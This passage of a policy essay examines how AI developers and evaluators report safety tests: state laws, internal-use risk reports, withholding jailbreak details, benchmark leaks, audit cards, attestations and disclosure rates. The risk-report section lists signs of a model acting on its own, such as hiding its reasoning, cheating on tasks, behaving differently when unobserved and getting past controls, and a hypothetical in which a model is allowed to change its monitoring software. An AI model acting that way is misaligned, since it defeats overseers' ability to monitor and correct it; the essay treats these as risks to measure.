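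State law could turn part of that promise into a legal duty. All three states can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, so a company that wrote the accord's audit into its framework would have to carry it out. But the same rule gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a careful company that commits to specific tests and dates has more commitments it could be fined for breaking.

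### A common format for internal use

Companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can examine them. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposes a single report format that would suit California, New York and the EU. The proposal predates the Illinois law and would require more than any of these rules do.

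The report covers the risk that a model does harm on its own initiative and the risk that an employee or contractor misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity, the three headings METR used in its study of four companies.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Scores on software and AI research tests; the share of the company's real coding tasks it can solve; its ability to hide its reasoning | Tests in which it seems to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; strange behaviour in daily use | Its permissions; the monitoring; results of attempts to get past the controls |
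| An insider misuses it | How much more it helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Staff vetting; records of security violations | The number of people with each level of access; logging |

Of the three kinds of argument, Delaney and colleagues expect "the model isn't able to do this" to weaken as models become more capable. "Our controls would catch it" must be backed by regular attempts to defeat the controls, because they can fail in unforeseen ways. In the long run, they think, safety will depend most on whether models are inclined to do harm, which is hard to measure.

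Whether a report is due depends on whether the system is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out; whether something has weakened the last safety argument; and whether three months have passed since the last report. Suppose the clinic model's developer files a report on 1 April about the version without refusal training, which its staff use for research. On 3 May, the developer lets that version change the company's monitoring software. This gives the model more opportunity to do harm unnoticed, so an update is due by 17 May. Under a purely quarterly schedule, officials would learn of the change in July.

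The report must also give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR explained that the model's limited ability as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Without this explanation, readers couldn't tell whether the tests were left out deliberately or by oversight. The section on insiders goes to regulators in a confidential annex, because a list of access rules and monitoring methods would show a dishonest employee what to avoid.

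The proposal seems too lenient in requiring the developer to argue only that internal use adds little risk beyond that of systems already available to the public. The report should also give the absolute risk.

### Three reasons to withhold information

Some details would help attackers. ISED warns that publishing a test of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in full would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. It advises evaluators to send such findings to the developer or a government institute, and to consider what a reader could infer from the details they do publish. If the dangerous part is a set of questions and answers about weapons, the evaluator can instead explain how experts wrote and checked the set, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps add artificial examples.

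Publication can also contaminate a test, so ISED recommends holding back part of every benchmark. Scores on the private part then show whether the public part has leaked. According to ISED, the private part has to be large, since developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

A larger question set also makes leaks easier to detect. Suppose an evaluator publishes 50 of its 150 questions, and a later model scores 70% on those and 55% on the 100 private ones. The 15-point gap could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 16 points. With 500 questions in each part, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a leak, provided the two parts were equally hard.

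SecureBio keeps private sets of this kind. It also puts canary strings in its tests. These are unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train for particular tasks. Giving only overall scores conflicts with Miller's request for enough data to compare two models question by question. SecureBio could resolve the conflict by calculating the paired difference itself and publishing it with its margin of error.

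Trade secrets are the weakest of the three reasons for withholding a safety result. The three state laws accept them as grounds for redaction, but ISED does not include them in its list of what evaluators should withhold. A developer's training recipe has commercial value, and its elicitation software, which it built to get the best performance from a model, may have commercial value too. A poor score on a safety test is embarrassing but reveals neither. A developer can protect its elicitation software and still report how many hours the testers spent and what kinds of tools the model had.

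### Who should see what?

Information that is too dangerous to publish may still be useful to a regulator or another laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers. The forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect its member companies' early thinking.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
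|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, an example question, how people did, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for the model's safety, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

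ISED distinguishes almost the same three audiences, but it says evaluators should be as open as possible by default and withhold details only for a reason. The forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. If a test is of an unfamiliar kind and nobody can be confident whether sharing its details is hazardous, ISED's approach would favour publishing them, while the forum's would favour withholding them.

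The forum's tiers also conflict with STREAM, which asks for elicitation methods in the public report. The forum puts them in tier 2, though it concedes that many experts would publish them. STREAM has the better case when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. The forum itself relays a similar argument, that an open report gives away less if the test found no dangerous ability.

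Many of the forum's categories depend on the results. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the developer may publish little more than the level of risk. Withholding dangerous details is reasonable, but tying disclosure to the results also lets a developer see whether they are flattering before deciding how much to disclose. The developer could avoid suspicion of selective reporting by stating before the test what it will publish for a low score and for a high one.

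### A redacted question that still informs

The forum wants each report on a benchmark to include one example question, with the dangerous part (such as the name of the virus) removed. The developer of the clinic model could publish this one from its written test:

> A beginner copies an attack on [product removed] from a public website and runs it against a clinic's server. The server answers other requests normally, but the attack stops with the message [message removed]. What is the most likely reason, and what should the beginner check next? The correct answer is that the attack was written for an older version of the product, so the beginner should check [method removed]. This question is of typical difficulty. We removed 24 words because together they would show which servers are open to the attack. Removing them doesn't change what the question tests. [Named institute] has read the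 full version and agrees.

Readers learn that the test is about finding the cause of a failure, that the model gets no list of options to choose from, and that a typical problem is fairly basic. A security expert could object that a beginner would find the answer with an ordinary web search, so a high score would be weak evidence of how much the model adds. Nobody could make that objection if the question and answer had been removed from the page.

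The last paragraph of the example is also useful for legal reasons. All three state laws require a developer to describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full text for five years. SecureBio also indicates whether the redacted material affects its conclusions, which the laws do not require. Removing a product name does not affect the argument, but removing the results of the strongest attack could change what a reader should believe, so the reader needs to be warned.

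### What makes an attestation credible

The institute named in the example gives an attestation, a statement by an independent party that it has checked information withheld from the public. The value of an attestation depends on what the checker could see, how long it had, its ties to the developer, who paid it and whether it was free to publish.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to report these circumstances, either as a separate document or as a section of a system card. An audit card has six parts:

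- who the auditors are, with their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose;
- how they did it;
- what access, computing power, time and money they had;
- how the developer chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Throughout the card, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They also state what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model. Staufer and colleagues based the list on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviews with ten experts. Governance rules cover some of these items far better than others. Of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks the researchers examined, only two included disclosure of the auditors' access and resources, and eight included matters such as how auditors are selected and paid. Published audits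 often omit the same information.

Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. SecureBio helped to develop AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and explains how it applies the standard's five headings: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information. Its practice can be compared with the audits that the Illinois General Assembly has made compulsory from 2028:

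| | SecureBio's stated practice | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Requests the model with and without safeguards, and reports if its access was insufficient | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions, though the developer may forbid notes and copies |
| Time | Discloses how long it had access | No minimum |
| Independence | Accepts no control by developers and discloses other conflicts | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
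| Payment | Sometimes accepts money for its costs, never tied to results, and discloses this | The developer may pay, but not according to the results |
| Publication | Publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate; the developer may point out business secrets but can't hide poor results | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |

SecureBio tests what a model can do, while the Illinois auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year. However, the audit report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal some weaknesses.

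Until timeframes are agreed, a report should at least give the dates of any outside evaluation, because "reviewed by outside experts" could mean three days or three months. METR, for example, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that the time an evaluation needs often conflicts with commercial pressure to release a model, and several wanted agreed timeframes.

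Payment remains a problem even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Illinois developer chooses its auditor and hires one every year, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Hiring the auditor for a fixed term of several years or letting someone else choose it would weaken this incentive. At a minimum, the report should disclose how the developer selected the auditor and how often it has hired the same one.

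For the intrusion benchmark, a useful attestation could read:

> Between 4 and 22 August, three of us checked the developer's intrusion results. We had all 200 transcripts, the practice servers and the version of the model without refusal training. We drew 40 of the 124 successful attempts at random and agreed with the score on every one. We did not assess whether the servers resemble a clinic's. The developer chose us from three bidders and paid a fixed fee agreed in advance. It could ask us to remove business secrets but not findings, and it asked for one removal, which does not affect our conclusion. This statement no longer applies if the developer trains the model further. [Names and signature]

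If 12 of the 124 successes had been errors, a random sample of 40 would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all 12. The attestation supports the score but explicitly leaves others to judge how closely the test servers resemble real ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator that arrives shortly before a release sees a finished model and whatever records the company hands over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

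METR spent weeks inside Anthropic earlier in the year and found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that a test of the released model wouldn't have revealed, which shows why a place inside a company could matter. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions or hesitate to criticise colleagues.

It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. NPR reported in October that outside testing had grown, but that doesn't necessarily mean that any outside evaluator has a permanent place inside either company. The companies could make this clear in their next system cards by stating who the evaluator is, when it started, which systems it can inspect and on what terms it may publish. Unless a company writes the pledge into its safety framework, the state laws give officials no obvious way to enforce it.

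### Can anyone check a claim of secrecy?

When a developer removes a passage "for public safety", only people who have read it know whether it would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company. An attestation arguably doesn't solve this problem, because the public must also trust the party making it, which may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

A named checker, though, can face consequences for a bad report. The Illinois audit report must list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version. Employees who assess serious risks can report violations to the state, and the law protects them from retaliation. Staufer and colleagues admit that disclosures are hard to verify,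 but point out that other fields also face fraud and handle it through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits.

This threat is limited because the law sets penalties for the developer but none for an auditor that signs a false report. The auditor mainly risks its reputation and whatever liability it has under other laws, and its reputation suffers only if the false report is exposed. If one in 20 false attestations were exposed, a dishonest auditor could expect to sign about 20 before being caught.

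The reply is convincing for questions of fact. If a checker confirms that the full report contains the same 62% as the public one, a later investigator can prove that claim true or false. But whether a passage would help an attacker is a matter of judgement, and a checker that let the developer withhold too much could always say it had been cautious.

Rules that the developer didn't write would leave less room for such generosity. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish by using its BioTIER test's list of requests that models should refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. An end date for secrecy would also help, because outsiders could then read what the developer had withheld and judge whether it had needed to be secret. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once the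 developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

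## How complete are published reports, and do standards improve them?

Secrecy explains only some of the gaps in published reports. Reed and colleagues compared three model reports with STREAM and point out that developers could fill other gaps by copying a few details, such as the number of questions, from a benchmark's original paper.

### Three reports against one standard

The reports covered OpenAI's o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. Some companies had published no report on their flagship model. STREAM did not exist when the three reports came out, so the grades reflect reporting without it and can't show whether it works.

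For most tests, two of the three researchers independently compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. A criterion counted as partly met if the report earned STREAM's half mark and fully met if it earned the full mark. All three then settled their disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might grade some items differently.

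The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test.

For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave the minimum information for some test, and for eight of those, at least one gave full information. No report met the minimum for the other seven. Under STREAM's scoring, a developer that matched the best report on each criterion would earn eight full points and eight half points, or 12 out of 23. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by learning from each other, but would still miss almost half of the points.

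Of the three reports, only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw a modest improvement but not how the model compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is not quite fair, because the experts took the harder multiple-response version and Gemini took the easier one.

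The seven unmet criteria include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Two reports from 2026 do better on some points. Reflection AI's report gives more detail about its test settings and graders, and Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 is clearer about which scores the company counted as notable. Only a full grading of recent cards could show how many of the seven criteria are now met.

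### What a count of 857 releases can show

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, ran a simpler check on far more models. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for a published safety result for each, such as a test of harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. The firm did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

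| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases fit neither group, presumably because their developers published something too general to count. Of the 31 results, 22 came after launch, too late for anyone who had already downloaded the model and built a product on it.

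The 3.6% is easy to misread because it depends on how SemiAnalysis counted models. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total consists of 741 product models and 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest would therefore have a result for 10% of its releases, while a company that releases a single model with one toxicity score would have a result for 100%. SemiAnalysis warns against turning the companies' rates into a safety ranking.

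The count also can't show whether a company tested its models privately. When DeepSeek released v3.2 in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety evaluation, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, but the company may have run tests without publishing the results. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says in a general document that it evaluates safety and runs simulated attacks, but SemiAnalysis excluded statements of this kind. Practice also varies between Chinese companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

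SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its count doesn't show that Chinese companies report less than American ones. The best-known American companies publish cards for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would include every model size, minor update and research model since 2021, two years before OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card. The American rate would probably be higher than the Chinese one, though perhaps much lower than readers would expect from the long cards for flagship models.

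The firm also found that, however releases are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. It found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

### Cards that came late or not at all

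American developers have also released important models without a card. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card in mid-April. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues graded followed on 27 June, 94 days after the first release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, since a company can call a model experimental while millions of people use it.

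OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A month later, it published a web page with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reason makes sense for tests of catastrophic risk if a more capable model has already passed them, but not for refusal rates or errors in health advice, which a business needs to know even if its chosen model is not the most capable.

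xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, and xAI published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, credits xAI and Z.ai with sharing more about how they assess risks than in the previous edition. Its reviewers still thought that companies' disclosures neglected important types of risk and that their outside reviewers were not truly independent.

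In all three cases, the developer published something after outsiders had noticed the gap. The timing doesn't prove that criticism prompted publication, since Google had promised a card and xAI may have been preparing one. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

### Do companies disclose more when somebody asks?

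The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that make foundation models (large models on which others build products) on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

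In 2023, the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did so. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. A list of questions therefore seems to have increased disclosure when researchers sent it to companies, discussed the answers with them and published the scores.

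The effect did not last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74%. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. AI21 Labs, one of the top three companies, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The researchers also made the index harder, which explains part of the fall. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution in comparing the old and new scores. Comparing scores on just the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, but nine are too few to judge a company well.

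A company's total score is also a poor measure of how well it reports its tests, because only about ten of the 100 indicators concern evaluations or risk thresholds. Others cover topics such as water use and the organisation chart. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluation results but say little about their methods and don't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

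Reports by outside evaluators have gaps as well. For the audit card proposal, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored each from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine items, without judging how good the evaluation was. The average was 0.86. These are the averages for six of the items:

| What the report should explain | Average score (0 to 2) |
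|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Their assumptions | 0.56 |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Twelve of the 20 reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. The British and American institutes' joint report on o1 scored 1.25, compared with 0.89 for OpenAI's own card, but both scored 0 for reporting how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Scores also varied within Google DeepMind, where four documents scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44.

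### What checklists achieved in other fields

Medicine has tried reporting standards for much longer. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, dates from 1996, and many journals endorse it. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner et al., 2012) combined 50 studies covering more than 16,000 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict level the reviewers used.

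These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that endorsing CONSORT improves reporting. Journals chose whether to endorse it, and those that did may already have had stricter editors. Many of the 50 studies were also small or of doubtful quality.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair and colleagues, 2019) found that asking for a completed checklist did little to improve reports of animal research. The journal PLOS ONE made this request for some of 1,689 manuscripts, chosen at random. It accepted 762 of the manuscripts, and none of these complied fully with the guidelines, with or without the request. Only one item clearly improved. With the request, 74% of papers described how the animals were housed and kept, compared with 52% without it.

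In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and encouraged them to share their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half the year before to about three-quarters. The conference introduced both measures together, so the rise can't be credited to the checklist alone. Only about a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. More than a third of authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results, which can't have been true for all of them.

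Hugging Face gives developers a template for model cards but mostly leaves the contents to them. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards for *What's documented in AI?* About 74% had something in the section on training, but only about 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 models that had poor ones or none, downloads tended to rise. The prospect of more downloads may give developers a reason to write a card, but not necessarily to include unflattering information.

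The evidence suggests that a standard helps most when somebody checks the finished report against it and the result has consequences. For system cards, the checker could be a regulator, an auditor or an outside group that publishes grades.

No one has tested STREAM this way. Suppose researchers grade a company's 2026 card and find that it meets 15 of 23 criteria for a biological test, up from 11 in 2025. STREAM might be the reason, but so might the new state laws, the European code or a larger safety team. The researchers could separate STREAM's effect from the others by also grading the cybersecurity tests in the same cards, because STREAM so far covers only chemical and biological tests. If the cybersecurity tests gained three criteria, almost as many as the biological test, STREAM probably had little effect. If they gained none, its effect would look much larger. The comparison could still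 understate the effect, since a team that learns to report one kind of test well may do the same for the other.

### Better reporting and better research

Even if reports clearly became more complete, the tests themselves might not have improved. For example, researchers can report that doctors in a clinical trial knew which treatment the next patient would receive, and so could steer healthier patients towards one group. The report would be complete on that point, but the trial would still be biased.

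Reporting can improve research indirectly. A developer that has to publish how closely its autograder agrees with experts has a reason to measure this, and may find and fix a fault in the autograder before release. Critics can also point out a flaw in one card that the developer corrects in the next. Both effects are plausible, but a study of how complete reports are can't detect them. Researchers would have to check the tests themselves, for example by re-marking a sample of answers from before and after the standard was introduced.

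Grading reports could also make them worse if developers cared mainly about the grade. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, or 45% across the two. If OpenAI had left out the second test, that figure would have risen to 55%, but readers would have learned less. Anyone who grades reports should therefore also record which tests a developer dropped since its last card, and why.

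### Objections to fuller reports

Some critics expect developers to respond to a standard by writing whatever earns the point. The error bars at NeurIPS suggest that these critics are partly right, and some scoring rules encourage this behaviour. Staufer and colleagues give full marks to a report that admits there was no review process and justifies its absence, and STREAM accepts a brief explanation for not validating an autograder. These rules are useful because an open admission tells readers more than silence does, but a total score counts the admission the same as an actual check. Graders could avoid this by publishing two columns, one for what the developer disclosed and one for what it did.

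A ranking also gives companies little reason to do more than their rivals. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Transparency Index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. A fixed minimum would work better for such companies, since one in the middle of the ranking could still fail it.

Length is a more serious problem. At two minutes a page, the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take more than ten and a half hours to read. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a reviewer who regularly reads such documents writes that he has to skip parts at that length. The review of the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the System Card*, concentrates on what had changed. If even dedicated readers skip parts, an important finding on page 240 may go unnoticed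 without anyone having hidden it.

But shorter cards would not help the people who use the details. An expert told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports at a high level, while the researchers found that evaluators use the reports more. A developer can serve both groups by opening the card with a few pages on the main results, the worst results and the changes since the last card, and moving the settings to an appendix. A reader who stops after this summary should reach the same conclusion as one who reads the whole card. For the intrusion benchmark, the summary would have to include the 78% from ten tries and the bypass that one tester found after 31 hours, as well as the 62%.

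The last objection is that detailed reporting favours large companies, which can pay people to do it. Staufer and colleagues accept that audit cards could be a burden for smaller organisations and for evaluations under time pressure. However, the Transparency Index scores give little sign that being small is the main obstacle. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google, Amazon or Meta, which were in a middle group that averaged 36. All of the top three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do.

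The time and money needed for reporting depend on the item. Writing down the number of questions, the token limit and the model version takes minutes if the testers kept notes. A human baseline can be expensive. In STREAM's invented example, the 15 experts needed for a single test would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM doesn't require a human baseline, and small developers could share the cost of one by using a benchmark that already has human results, provided they keep the same questions and answer format.
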